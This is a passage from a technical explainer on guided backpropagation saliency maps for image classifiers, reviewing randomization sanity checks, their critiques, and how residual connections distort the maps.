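If the maps $M_m$ are all close to a single map $F(x)$, the sum is approximately $F(x)$ times a positive number. Choosing another class changes this number, which only sets the overall brightness, and scaling the map for display removes that change.

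As evidence for this condition, Nie and colleagues picked two units of this layer at random, the 26th and the 44th, and plotted histograms of the weights leading into each. Both histograms looked like narrow Gaussians and were almost identical. From this they infer that all units in the layer have nearly the same guided map.

The inference is plausible but unproven. A histogram shows how often each weight value occurs, but not where. The weights $(1,1,-1,-1)$ and $(-1,-1,1,1)$ have the same histogram, yet any input that excites a unit with one set inhibits a unit with the other. The inference would hold if the positions of the weights were effectively random, because the averaging argument would then apply again one level up. Training must put some order into the positions, or the network could not classify anything. Experiments are needed to determine whether this order is strong enough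 to make the maps differ between classes.

### Tests on VGG-16

Nie and colleagues took 10,000 ImageNet images, chose two classes at random for each, and computed the Euclidean distance between the maps for those two classes. In the trained VGG-16, the average distance was much larger for gradient maps than for guided backpropagation or DeconvNet maps, and slightly smaller for guided backpropagation than for DeconvNet.

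A large distance between the maps for two classes does not in itself mean that the maps are good explanations. The gradient maps also differed greatly between classes in a VGG-16 with random weights, where they are noise, and two samples of noise are far apart. The small distance is the informative result, because a reader can learn very little about the class from a map that barely changes between classes. However, two classes drawn at random from ImageNet's thousand are rarely both in the picture, so the test mostly compares explanations for absent objects. The Grad-CAM paper includes one photograph where both classes are present, a cat and a dog, and their guided maps are nearly identical.

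In another experiment, the researchers altered a photograph of a panda with the fast gradient sign method, which shifts every pixel by a tiny amount in the direction that most increases the network's error. The picture still looked like a panda to a person, but VGG-16 labelled it "busby", a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed markedly. The guided backpropagation and DeconvNet maps stayed almost the same, and the guided map for "busby" still showed the panda.

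A small alteration might flip the label while changing hardly any ReLUs, in which case a good map should stay much the same. Kim and colleagues raised this possibility after repeating the test on another network, Inception V4, where none of the methods produced a noticeably different map for some images. This objection is weaker for the panda, because the true gradient did change. But gradient maps may also fluctuate under small changes that leave the label alone, and some of the panda's change could be of this kind. Comparing it with the effect of a random alteration of the same size would show how much.

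In the most informative experiment, Nie and colleagues loaded VGG-16's trained weights from the lowest layer up to a chosen layer and left the layers above it random. As they extended the trained weights into the last group of convolutional layers, the guided map lost more and more of the background. Loading trained weights into the remaining layers, including the fully connected ones, barely changed the map further.

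The fully connected layers of VGG-16 use detected features to choose between classes such as "cat" and "dog". If those layers have random weights, the network still detects features, but its choice of class is arbitrary. A reader who sees only the guided map could not tell this network from the trained one.

They also did the reverse, randomizing a single layer and keeping the trained weights in all the others. The map was blurry when the lowest layer was randomized. It was clean but kept much of the background when the layer was in the middle of the convolutional part, and clean with little background when the layer was near the top of that part. So the lower layers influence the map more than the higher ones.

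Nie and colleagues conclude in their abstract that the image recovery is "unrelated to the network decisions", but their experiments do not fully support this claim. The convolutional weights clearly affect the map, and every logit depends on the features that those weights detect. The map does not show how the network weighed those features for one class against another.

A simple edge detector, which uses no network and just subtracts from each pixel its neighbour on the left, gave similar results. For three sample photographs, its output looked very similar to the guided map from the trained VGG-16. The detector marked every change of brightness along a row, including those in grass or foliage, while guided backpropagation left out some of the background patches. The network's visible contribution was therefore to remove part of the background, which is less than one would expect from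 the sharp outlines of the animal.

If the maps mostly follow the image, they should also mark detail that has nothing to do with the class. Kim and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They replaced the upper left corner of every training image with the same 10 by 10 block of random pixels and trained a network on these images. Test accuracy hardly changed. The block could not help distinguish the classes because it was the same in every image, so they reasoned that a sound method should assign it almost no attribution. Guided backpropagation assigned it a non-trivial share of the total attribution.

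The true gradient was also non-zero on the block, so the backward ReLU cannot be the only cause. Kim and colleagues argue that networks do not filter out irrelevant features in the forward pass, so some units respond to the block and carry signals back to it. But the gradient may be correct here. The block never varied during training, so the network was not trained to ignore changes in it, and changing those pixels might really alter the score. Guided backpropagation's result is harder to justify this way because the method does not measure the effect of a change.

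### The choice of unit hardly matters

In 2016, two years before Nie and colleagues published their theorem, Mahendran and Vedaldi reached a similar view by experiment in *Salient deconvolutional networks*. They ran AlexNet and VGG-16 backwards with eight combinations of rules for the ReLU and pooling layers. The combination they named DeSaliNet applies both the forward mask and the backward ReLU, as guided backpropagation does. Object outlines appeared only in the combinations with the backward ReLU. With both ReLU rules, the outlines remained even when the pooling layers sent every signal to the centre of its window instead of to the recorded position of the maximum.

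Mahendran and Vedaldi then tested how much the picture depends on the unit it is supposed to explain. A backward pass uses a starting signal, which selects a unit, and a record of the forward pass, which consists of the ReLU masks and the pooling switches. They kept the record from one image of a house and varied the starting signal, using the most active unit, another unit chosen at random, and a random positive mixture of all the units in the layer. The pictures barely differed, and they differed least for the deepest layers.

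Their result helps explain why the early demonstrations looked convincing. Zeiler and Fergus searched a large collection for the images that most strongly activated a given unit, then applied DeconvNet to those images. These images were already good examples of what the unit responds to, so a method that only traced their main outlines would seem to reveal the unit's preferred pattern.

The limited area of some maps can mislead in the same way, by suggesting that the unit singled out part of the image. A unit below the fully connected layers is connected only to a limited region of the image, with fewer connections towards the edge of that region, so its map covers only part of the image. Mahendran and Vedaldi found this when they visualised a unit in the last pooling layer, and the map had a similar extent when they used random filters in the backward pass.

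Mahendran and Vedaldi explain the dominance of the masks and switches with an analogy from signal processing. The Fourier transform writes an image as a sum of waves, each with an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (its position). If one replaces the amplitudes with random numbers but keeps the phases, the outlines of the original picture remain recognisable. The masks and switches similarly record where filters were active but not how strongly. Forward activations are never negative, and the backward ReLU makes the backward signals non-negative too, so every filter enters the sum with the correct sign and a light-to-dark edge comes back as light to dark. When Mahendran and Vedaldi fed a random positive signal into the backward pass, the result resembled an image with randomised amplitudes. In the later derivation by Nie and colleagues, the positive mean of the rectified output weights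 preserves the sign instead.

They also measured how much of the image this record contains by training networks to reconstruct the image from a layer's output, with the masks, the switches or both as extra information. With both, the reconstruction error was 15% lower than with the switches alone and 46% lower than with the masks alone, so the switches evidently hold more information about the image than the masks. However, the two ReLU rules affected the maps themselves more than the switches did.

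The two papers seem to disagree about the true gradient. Mahendran and Vedaldi found that gradient maps, too, looked much the same whichever unit they started from, but Nie and colleagues found that gradient maps changed greatly with the class. The findings may differ because the papers compared the maps in different ways. Mahendran and Vedaldi judged by eye, and a gradient map looks like a diffuse cloud over the main object. Nie and colleagues used the Euclidean distance, which compares the maps pixel by pixel, so it can be large when the fine pattern inside the cloud changes but the cloud stays in place. If this explanation is right, someone who looks at an unprocessed gradient map may not learn much about the class either, even though the pixel values contain that information.

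The strongest evidence that guided maps are more than a copy of the image also comes from Mahendran and Vedaldi. They used the maps to cut out the foreground object in 4,276 ImageNet photographs that had correct outlines available. For each photograph, they made the map of the most active class unit and passed it to GrabCut, a program that turns a rough indication of an object into a precise outline. As a baseline, they gave GrabCut the same blob for every image. The overlap score below is the area inside both the computed and correct outlines, divided by the area inside at least one of them.

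| Map given to GrabCut | AlexNet: pixels correct | AlexNet: overlap | VGG-16: pixels correct | VGG-16: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 82.82% | 57.07% | 82.45% | 56.33% |
| Guided rule (DeSaliNet) | 82.31% | 55.57% | 83.29% | 56.25% |
| DeconvNet | 75.85% | 48.26% | 76.52% | 48.16% |
| Fixed blob, no network | 78.97% | 46.27% | 78.97% | 46.27% |

The guided rule did clearly better than the blob and nearly as well as a specialised method by Guillaumin, Küttel and Ferrari, which reached 84.4% and 57.3% with much more detailed training data. The networks had been trained on only 215 of the 445 kinds of object in the photographs, so they had apparently learned what foreground objects look like in general, and the guided map reflects this.

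The selection comes from the forward mask. DeconvNet, which lacks this mask, did about as well as the blob. The gradient did as well as the guided rule, so the crisper outlines did not help find the object. Mahendran and Vedaldi suspect that GrabCut even works better with a diffuse map, because a map concentrated on an object's boundary can leave holes in its interior. The object that stands out is whichever one the network detected in the forward pass, and starting the backward pass from a different class unit does not change it.

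## Whether the maps change with the weights, and whether that test is fair

The forward pass determines which object stands out in a guided map, so the map must depend to some degree on the network's weights. One can measure how much by randomizing the weights and computing the map again. Adebayo and colleagues turned this idea into a general test of explanation methods, and guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM did badly on it. Other researchers later found a bug in the experiment, confirmed part of the result by other means, and disputed whether the test measures explanation quality.

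### Replacing trained weights with random ones

A randomization test computes the map of one image twice, once with the trained weights and once with some or all of them replaced by random numbers. If the two maps are the same, the map contains no information about the weights that changed.

Adebayo and colleagues randomized the weights in two ways. Cascading randomization starts with the layer that produces the logits and moves down towards the input, randomizing one more layer at each step. The first step alone makes the network's outputs meaningless, because the logits become arbitrary mixtures of features that the layers below still detect correctly. Single-layer randomization changes one layer at a time and keeps the trained weights in the others, which shows where in the network the map gets its content.

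In another test, the researchers shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it gave the shuffled label for more than 95% of the images. Such a network has memorised its training set and does no better than chance on new images. A map that reflects what a network has learned about its classes should therefore look different for this network than for one trained on the correct labels.

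Most of the tests used three kinds of network. Inception v3, a large classifier of ImageNet photographs, ranks the right class among its top five for 93.9% of test images. The researchers randomized its weights block by block in 17 steps. The other two, a small convolutional network and a fully connected network, classified small pictures of clothing and the handwritten digits of MNIST, with test accuracies on the digits of 99.2% and 98.7%. The researchers drew the new weights from a truncated normal distribution, and a uniform distribution gave the same results.

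The paper compared maps using several measures. Rank correlation measures how closely two maps agree when their pixels are ranked by value. SSIM compares the maps in small windows, and another measure compares the directions of edges in blocks of 16 by 16 pixels. All of them give 1 for identical maps and almost 0 for unrelated ones. For example, the average SSIM between gradient maps of 50 ImageNet images and random noise was 0.00027.

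Rank correlation can be computed on signed or absolute values, and the two results can be opposite. Suppose a map gives three pixels the values 3, −2 and 1, and randomizing the weights changes them to −3, 2 and −1. The order of the signed values has reversed, so their rank correlation is −1, even though the absolute values are unchanged and have a rank correlation of 1.

Adebayo and colleagues concluded that the gradient map and Grad-CAM pass the randomization test and that guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM fail it. Grad-CAM's pass is less clear when measured by SSIM, because its scores are close to those of the guided methods. This is probably because Grad-CAM maps are smooth blobs, and two smooth blobs can agree in many small windows even when their peaks are in different places.

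They also asked why maps from random networks look like drawings of the image, and worked out the answer for a very small network. It slides one filter $w$ of 3 by 3 weights over a grey image, applies a ReLU at every position, and adds up the results. Let $a_{ij}$ be 1 where the ReLU is active and 0 where it is off. Away from the border, the gradient at a pixel is

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_{ij}}=\sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{l=-1}^{1}a_{i+k,\,j+l}\,w_{kl}$$

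The gradient depends only on which of the nine ReLUs around the pixel are active. In a uniform region they are usually all active or all off, so every pixel there gets the same value. Along an edge only some are active, so the gradient is different and the edge appears in the map.

In this network the guided map equals the gradient map, because the final sum sends a signal of $+1$ to every ReLU and the backward ReLU removes nothing. Convolution and the forward mask can therefore trace edges without the backward ReLU. In larger networks the signals have both signs. Cancellation then removes the image from the true gradient of a random network, as Nie and colleagues showed, but guided backpropagation preserves it.

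### The bug, and what survives it

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020) repeated the test in *When Explanations Lie* and got guided maps that differed from those in the original paper. They report in a footnote that they confirmed a bug in the original code. The bug had kept the guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM maps from changing when the randomization reached the early layers, those nearest the pixels.

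The strongest form of the original claim was therefore wrong, because guided maps do change when the early layers lose their trained weights. Nie and colleagues had already seen signs of this in their single-layer experiments, where the map became blurry when they randomized the lowest layer of VGG-16. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, the 2024 review, still lists guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM as independent of the model's parameters and of its training data.

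In their appendix, Adebayo and colleagues compare guided maps of an X-ray of a child's skeleton from a trained Inception v4 network and from the same network with completely random weights, and call them "virtually indistinguishable". This comparison should be read with particular caution because it also randomizes the early layers, where the bug had its effect.

The finding that guided backpropagation is insensitive to the later layers still holds. When Sixt and colleagues randomized only the last layer of VGG-16, which turns 4,096 features into 1,000 logits, the guided map stayed the same. They argue that a method whose maps do not depend on the last layer cannot explain the prediction faithfully.

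### Signals that lose their origin

Besides rerunning the test, Sixt and colleagues examined a group of methods that change the backward pass, including guided backpropagation, DeconvNet, Rectified Gradient and several forms of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP is a family of rules that distribute the value of the logit back through the layers. The researchers used VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a small CIFAR-10 network with four convolutional and two fully connected layers, with 200 validation images for each result.

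Their simplest test keeps the weights fixed and measures the SSIM between the map for the correct class and the map for a randomly chosen logit. For one group of methods, the SSIM was very close to 1, so the map was practically the same whichever logit it was meant to explain. For the other group, it was between 0.4 and 0.8. Even methods that respond to the class therefore produce fairly similar maps for two classes, which fits the view of Arras and colleagues that the maps should not be required to differ completely.

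Cascading randomization produced the same two groups. The maps that did not depend on the logit also stayed similar when randomization went past the fully connected layers into the convolutional ones. The grouping was the same on ResNet-50 as on VGG-16.

To see where in the backward pass the information disappears, the researchers introduced a measure called cosine similarity convergence. It works as follows:

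1. Run an image through the trained network and keep the record of the forward pass.
2. Choose an upper layer and replace the backward signal there with a vector of random normal numbers, $v_1$.
3. Send this signal down towards the pixels by the method's own rule, and save it at every layer.
4. Do the same with a second random vector, $v_2$.
5. At every layer, compute the cosine of the angle between the two signals, $\cos(a,b)=a\cdot b\,/\,(\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert)$.

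Two random high-dimensional vectors are nearly perpendicular, so the cosine between the starting signals is near 0. If it rises to 1 as the signals move back to the input, they end up pointing in the same direction. They can then differ only in scale, and normalizing the map for display removes that difference. The class to be explained enters the calculation only through the starting signal, so the resulting map barely depends on the class.

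The researchers used five random vectors for each image, which gave 1,000 paths per network, and compared signals separately at each position of a convolutional layer. The cosine rose to at least 0.99 for all the modified methods except DeepLIFT and one form of LRP. DeepLIFT compares the network's activations with those for a reference input, and this form of LRP equals the gradient multiplied by the image in networks of this kind.

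For some of the failing methods, Sixt and colleagues proved that this has to happen. Several LRP rules multiply the signal at each layer by a matrix that contains no negative numbers. Take the matrix

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}$$

and the perpendicular signals $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$.

| Multiplications by $A$ | First signal | Second signal | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 |
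| 1 | (2, 1) | (1, 2) | 0.800 |
| 2 | (5, 4) | (4, 5) | 0.976 |
| 3 | (14, 13) | (13, 14) | 0.997 |

Every multiplication mixes the components with positive weights, so both signals move towards $(1,1)$. A matrix with negative entries may not do this. For example, the matrix with rows $(1,-1)$ and $(1,1)$ turns every vector by 45 degrees, so the two signals stay perpendicular no matter how many times it is applied.

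Their theorem states that a long product of non-negative matrices approaches a rank-1 matrix if the matrices converge to a limit with no zero columns and no two perpendicular columns. A rank-1 matrix has the form $c\,\gamma^{T}$, where $c$ and $\gamma$ are vectors. Multiplying it by any signal $v$ from above gives $c\,(\gamma^{T}v)$, which is the fixed vector $c$ times a number, so the signal affects only the number and not the direction.

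This theorem does not cover guided backpropagation, whose backward pass multiplies by the network's ordinary weights, many of them negative, and rectifies the signal between multiplications. Rectification is not multiplication by a fixed matrix. Rectifying 1 and −1 separately and then adding gives $1+0=1$, but adding them first and then rectifying gives 0. Sixt and colleagues also call the method non-linear and its failure a different one. For that failure, they rely on their own measurements and on the analysis by Nie and colleagues.

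A short calculation with random weights shows how rectification alone can draw two signals together. Suppose that their cosine is $\rho$ when they enter a wide layer. Random weights with mean zero preserve the angle on average, so each unit receives a pair of normally distributed values with correlation $\rho$. Rectifying both gives signals with the cosine

$$\rho'=\frac{\sqrt{1-\rho^2}+\rho\,(\pi-\arccos\rho)}{\pi}$$

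Two unrelated signals start with a cosine of $\rho=0$. The first backward ReLU raises it to $\rho'=1/\pi$, about 0.32, because it removes the negative values from both signals. The next three raise it to 0.49, 0.60 and 0.68, and after fifteen, the number of ReLUs in VGG-16, it is about 0.92. Without the backward ReLU it would have stayed near 0. The calculation assumes that the weights are random and that the forward mask is independent of them. Trained weights are not random, and the independence holds only roughly. The measured values of 0.99 and more suggest that training pulls the signals even closer together.

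Sixt and colleagues came closest to testing the cause experimentally when they modified DeepLIFT, which tracks positive and negative contributions separately but lets them affect each other at every linear layer. When they removed this interaction, the signals converged, as in the methods that failed. They conclude that negative contributions are essential for avoiding the problem, though DeepLIFT's rules differ from those of guided backpropagation.

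Sixt and colleagues point out that users have no correct map to compare with, so they can easily blame the network for a strange explanation instead of noticing the defect. Most pictures in the standard collections also show only one kind of object, so nobody asks for the map of a second class. Sixt and colleagues allow that the defect may not matter much for some purposes. Alzheimer's disease, for example, affects the whole brain, so local features of the scan may be enough to indicate it.

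### Bad at randomization, good at occlusion

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) challenged the use of the test in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations*. They ran cascading randomization and an occlusion test on the first 1,000 images of the ImageNet validation set, with ResNet-50 and two other modern networks. In cascading randomization, guided backpropagation did worse than the gradient, the gradient multiplied by the image, and integrated gradients, a method that averages gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. But in the occlusion test it beat all three, by what they describe as a substantial margin.

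The occlusion test is a form of the usual test of faithfulness. It measured how far the network's probability for the class fell as the 30 patches with the highest average values in the map were replaced, one after another, with the same patches from a blurred copy of the image. The patches were 8 and 15 pixels wide.

The method that fails the randomization test does better at finding the pixels that matter, which should not happen if the test measured the quality of an explanation. Binder and colleagues attribute this disagreement to two shortcomings of the test.

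Noise improves the score. Suppose that in a small window two maps have the means $m$ and $m'$, the variances $v$ and $v'$, and the covariance $q$. Their SSIM there is

$$\mathrm{SSIM}=\frac{k_1+2mm'}{k_1+m^2+m'^2}\cdot\frac{k_2+2q}{k_2+v+v'}$$

where $k_1$ and $k_2$ are small constants. Let the means be equal, so that the first fraction is 1, and let both variances be 0.05. For maps with values between 0 and 1, a usual choice for $k_2$ is 0.0009. If the maps are identical, the covariance is also 0.05 and the SSIM is 1. With no covariance it drops to 0.009. Binder and colleagues prove that, among maps whose covariance is not negative, zero covariance gives the lowest expected SSIM. Pure noise has zero covariance.

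For calibration, Adebayo and colleagues measured an average SSIM of 0.00023 between independent maps of Gaussian noise. A method that returned fresh noise each time, without using the network, would therefore pass the test with an almost perfect score. Adding noise to a map can also improve a poor score. In the example above, adding independent noise to two identical maps, with a variance equal to the map's own, lowers the SSIM from 1 to about 0.5, although the maps explain no more than before.

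Other measures have the same weakness. Binder and colleagues scaled every map to an average squared value of 1 and computed the mean squared difference between maps before and after randomization. Two unrelated maps with mean zero differ by 2 on this scale. The gradient and integrated gradients maps differed by close to 2, about what noise would give.

Gradient maps of deep ReLU networks resemble noise because the gradient changes abruptly from one input to the next. Woerl (2023), in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, adds that maps can vary with the training run even after smoothing, which averages the gradients of many slightly altered copies of the image. So when a gradient map changes completely after the weights are randomized, part of the change may have little to do with the network's decision. Woerl also notes that suppressing negative contributions, as guided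 backpropagation does, makes the map less noisy but seems to detach it from training.

The test's other shortcoming is that randomizing the top layers leaves much of the network intact, so a good map should not change completely. Binder and colleagues write the network as $g(\phi(x))$, where $\phi$ is the part below the randomized layers and $g$ the part above. If $\phi$ does not respond to a pixel, the output cannot respond to it whatever $g$ is, so that pixel should be dark in the maps from both before and after randomization. They kept the lower layers of VGG-16, randomized the rest, and applied LRP. The surface of a lake, grass and skin remained unimportant, while the outline of a fish and a golf ball still stood out.

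Strong activations also tend to remain influential. Suppose a unit receives a group of large activations and an equally numerous group of small ones, each large value at least ten times any small one, and all the weights are random. Given that the large group contributes a positive amount, the probability that the small group contributes at least as much is no more than 3.2%. The general bound is

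$$P\le\frac12-\frac1\pi\arctan\!\left(K\sqrt{\frac{n_L}{n_S}}\right)$$

with $K$ the ratio between the activations and $n_L$ and $n_S$ the sizes of the groups. If the small group has nine times as many members, the bound rises to 9.3%. Regions that excite the lower layers strongly are therefore likely to matter to the output even after randomization.

Residual networks have a further source of stability. Binder and colleagues randomized single layers of a ResNet-34 and plotted its thousand logits before and after, for three images. The logits remained clearly correlated. The skip connection had carried the block's input past the random layer, and so part of the original answer reached the output. They describe the local behaviour of such a network as a sum

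$$\hat f(x;\theta)=A(x;\theta)+B(x)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the randomized weights and $B$ for what passes around them. An explanation that adds up in the same way has a part belonging to $B$ that should stay as it is. In their LRP maps, the part that came through the skip connection hardly changed and dominated the total. For a faithful method, the only ways to score better would be to hide this part or to bury it in noise.

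### How far the objection reaches

The noise argument shows that methods should not be ranked by similarity score. If one method's maps have an SSIM of 0.1 after randomization and another's have 0.3, the difference may come from noise, smoothness or a real dependence on the weights, and the score cannot distinguish between these. Binder and colleagues accept that changing the parameters should affect the explanation, but say the similarity score should serve only as a "binary test" of whether there is an effect.

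A low correlation between maps made before and after cascading randomization shows that the maps are not simple edge drawings, but not that they mark the right regions, since shuffled pixels would also give a low correlation. Researchers still infer more than this from low scores. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports low correlations for its maps and takes them to suggest that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees".

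Independent noise added to two maps only makes them less alike, so it can explain a low similarity but cannot explain why guided maps stay the same when the weights change. Anyone defending guided maps has to argue that the network itself changed too little to warrant a different map.

That defence works less well for objects that the lower layers detect than for the background. A meadow that no lower layer responds to should stay dark whatever the weights above, so some of the similarity between guided maps is legitimate. But when random weights replace the final layer, a strongly detected cat may count for or against the chosen logit with about equal probability. The theorem about large activations covers the size of a contribution but not its sign. Binder and colleagues themselves stress that such tests should compare signed maps. Guided backpropagation discards negative gradients at every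 ReLU, so its maps can show little of this reversal.

The argument that large activations lead to large values in the map requires that a bigger contribution to a unit receive a bigger share of the explanation. Binder and colleagues prove this for the gradient multiplied by the image, for one form of LRP, and for Shapley values, which divide a score among inputs by a rule from game theory. They do not prove it for guided backpropagation, although they observe that its maps are consistent with their account.

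The argument from skip connections applies only when the randomized layer lies inside a residual block, where the input can bypass it. No skip connection bypasses the final linear layer of a ResNet. Cascading randomization replaces that layer first, which makes the logits arbitrary whether or not earlier layers have skip connections. An unchanged output therefore cannot explain the similarity of the maps that Sixt and colleagues found on ResNet-50.

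The random-logit test avoids the objections about damaged networks because it leaves the trained weights and activations unchanged and changes only the class being explained. Similar maps for two classes could still be correct if the evidence for both lies in the same place, which may often be so when neither class is in the image. But in the Grad-CAM paper's photograph of a cat and a dog, Grad-CAM separated the animals, while the guided backpropagation maps for the two classes were nearly identical. If a network finds the evidence for "tiger cat" and "boxer" in different places, the same map for both cannot explain why it scores one class above the other.

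The good result in the occlusion test is compatible with this. Most ImageNet photographs have one main object, so a map that marks whatever the lower layers detected will usually mark that object, and blurring the object will lower the score of the correct class. The same map would do as well if someone presented it as the explanation of another class. The test may also favor guided backpropagation because blurring removes fine detail, which is where guided maps are strongest. An edge detector would have been a useful baseline, but Binder and colleagues did not include one in their comparison.

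### The choice of task

The result of a randomization test also depends on the images. An MNIST digit is a white shape on a black background, so any map that follows the foreground will trace the digit, whether the network is trained or random. The two maps will then look similar in the test even if the method does depend on the weights.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, designed tasks that avoid this. They put two objects in each picture, such as a digit and a geometric shape. One network learned to name the digit and another the shape, so their answers to the same picture depended on different objects. A third network of the same design had random weights. A sound method should mark the digit for the first network and the shape for the second.

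Guided backpropagation and the ordinary gradient both produced maps that highlighted the object that determined the label and looked different from their maps of the random network. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that randomization tests give no reason to prefer one method to the other.

This experiment is the best evidence that guided maps can carry information about what a network has learned. It is consistent with the failure on the last layer because it compares separate networks. A network trained only to name digits doesn't need to detect shapes, so its convolutional layers can learn to ignore them. The forward mask then removes the shape from the map, regardless of the layers that choose the class. To test whether the maps depend on the chosen class, one would train a single network to name both objects and compute a map for each from the same picture. The lower layers would have to respond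 to both the digit and the shape, so the backward pass would have to separate them.

For some methods, the result also depends on whether one compares signed or absolute values. Adebayo and colleagues compared mostly absolute values, and integrated gradients failed. As Binder and colleagues point out, a 2018 note by Sundararajan and Taly on an earlier paper by Adebayo and others had already shown that the method passes when one compares signed values. Integrated gradients multiplies an averaged gradient by the image, so if randomization scrambles the gradient, the signs become random but bright pixels still tend to have large absolute values. The absolute map then still resembles the image for reasons unrelated to the weights.

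Guided backpropagation has a different problem, because it does not multiply by the image. Its backward ReLU prevents positive and negative values from cancelling during the backward pass, and restoring the signs at the end cannot recover those cancellations.

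## What residual connections do to the maps

In a residual block, the backward signal reaches the block's input both through the layers and along the skip connection. The backward ReLU can delete the signal that comes through the layers, but not the signal from the skip connection. If the layers weaken the input's effect on the score, their signal partly cancels the skip signal in the true gradient. Guided backpropagation omits this cancellation and keeps the full skip signal. This conclusion and the small examples that illustrate it follow algebraically from the guided rule. They are not published findings, and they don't show how often trained networks contain such blocks.

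### The rule for one block

Take the simplest block,

$$h'=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(h+W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1h)\big)$$

and let $R'$ be the signal that arrives at its output. The formula omits normalization layers, which in a trained network only rescale and shift each channel. The signal first meets the outer ReLU, which applies the forward mask and the backward ReLU:

$$u=\mathbb{1}[h'>0]\odot\max(0,R')$$

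From the addition, $u$ goes down both routes. It reaches $h$ unchanged along the skip connection. On the other route, the branch, it becomes $W_2^{T}u$, the inner ReLU masks and rectifies it, and $W_1^{T}$ carries the result to $h$. The total is

$$R=u+W_1^{T}\Big(\mathbb{1}[W_1h>0]\odot\max(0,\,W_2^{T}u)\Big)$$

The true gradient has the same form without the two rectifications. A negative entry in $W_2^{T}u$ belongs to an inner unit that works against the signal in $u$, and the guided rule sets that entry to zero. Unlike a plain layer, a residual block still passes $u$ back to $h$ through the skip connection.

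Suppose a score depends on two inputs, $x_1=x_2=1$. Each passes through its own chain of ten blocks with one unit per layer and $W_1=1$, and the score is the sum of the two ends. In the first chain $W_2=-0.5$, so every block computes $h-0.5h$ and halves its input. In the second chain $W_2=0$, and the input passes through unchanged. The score is

$$S=\frac{x_1}{1024}+x_2$$

and the gradient is about $(0.001,\,1)$. In the guided pass, a signal of 1 enters the top block of the first chain. The branch turns it into $-0.5$, the inner ReLU sets that to zero, and the skip connection delivers the original 1. The same thing happens in all ten blocks, so the guided map is $(1,1)$. Setting $x_1$ to zero would lower the score by 0.1%, and setting $x_2$ to zero would lower it by 99.9%, but the two inputs are equally bright in the map.

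A plain layer $\mathrm{ReLU}(0.5h)$ also halves its input, and ten of them give the correct guided value of 0.001. The residual chain goes wrong because it computes 0.5 as $1-0.5$. Single units at $h=1$ show how the result varies with the wiring:

| Layer or block | True derivative | Guided value |
|---|---|---|
| $\mathrm{ReLU}(0.5h)$ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $\mathrm{ReLU}(1-0.5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(h))$ | −0.5 | 0 |
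| $\mathrm{ReLU}(h-0.5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(h))$ | 0.5 | 1 |
| $\mathrm{ReLU}(h-0.99\,\mathrm{ReLU}(h))$ | 0.01 | 1 |
| $\mathrm{ReLU}(h-1.5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(h)+1)$ | −0.5 | 1 |

The first two rows have no skip connection. In the second, the guided rule returns zero, which hides an inhibitory weight. In the last three rows, the skip connection restores the full signal however strong the inhibition is, even where the input lowers the output. The forward mask stops the signal only when the branch switches the outer ReLU off.

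A plain network can contain the same fault. The values that enter a block are usually outputs of an earlier ReLU, so they are never negative and another ReLU would not change them. A plain layer could therefore copy $h$ with a weight of 1 alongside its other units and behave like a skip connection. The two-ReLU example $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)$ loses its cancellation in the same way. A residual network adds a guaranteed positive route around the layers in most of its blocks, which a plain network would have to learn.

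The guarantee does not cover every block. In PyTorch's *Source code for torchvision.models.resnet*, which defines the ready-made ResNets that many researchers use, 4 of ResNet-50's 16 blocks have a convolution on the skip connection to match sizes. The convolution's weights can be negative, so the signal does not return unchanged in these blocks.

### Paths that no longer add up

The true gradient of a residual network is a sum over paths. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Skip Connections Matter*, wrote it for three blocks of the form $z_{i+1}=z_i+f_{i+1}(z_i)$, without a ReLU after the addition, as

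$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_0}=\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_3}\Big(1+\frac{\partial f_3}{\partial z_2}\Big)\Big(1+\frac{\partial f_2}{\partial z_1}\Big)\Big(1+\frac{\partial f_1}{\partial z_0}\Big)$$

where $\ell$ is the quantity to differentiate. Multiplying out the brackets gives eight terms, one for each way of choosing the skip connection or the branch at every block. Ten blocks have 1,024 paths. In the chain with $W_2=-0.5$ they add up to

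$$(1-0.5)^{10}=1-5+11.25-15+\dots+\frac{1}{1024}=\frac{1}{1024}$$

Large positive and negative terms cancel almost completely in the gradient. Guided backpropagation keeps only the path that takes all ten skip connections, so its value is 1, even though the positive paths add up to 28.8. It drops the other positive paths because each passes through an inhibitory branch. For example, a path through two inhibitory branches contributes $(-0.5)(-0.5)=+0.25$ to the gradient, but guided backpropagation drops it at the first branch.

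That surviving path weakens Joshi and Guerzhoy's interpretation that a highlighted pixel has at least one active, positive path to the output. In a stretch of blocks with unmodified skip connections, the skip connections alone give each unit such a path as long as its channel stays active. We can therefore infer little from the path about what the layers do with the unit.

Nor is the guided signal a sum over whichever paths survive. Consider the block

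$$h'=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(h+a\,\mathrm{ReLU}(3-h)\big)$$

at $h=1$. The signal through the branch is $-a$, because the negative weight comes after the inner ReLU on the way back and nothing rectifies it there. With $a=0.5$, the skip connection and the branch together give $1-0.5=0.5$, which is correct. With $a=1.5$ they give $-0.5$. The outer ReLU of the block below sets this to zero, and the skip connection's contribution disappears along with the branch's. Rectifying the two separately would have left 1. Whether a path survives therefore depends on the other paths it meets, so guided backpropagation cannot assign each path a contribution of its own.

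### Where the ReLUs stand

The same block also shows that a branch can reduce the guided signal if its first layer has negative weights. The variant from *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks* removes this possibility. It normalizes and rectifies the input before each convolution and puts no ReLU on the skip connection. With one normalization layer written out, a block is

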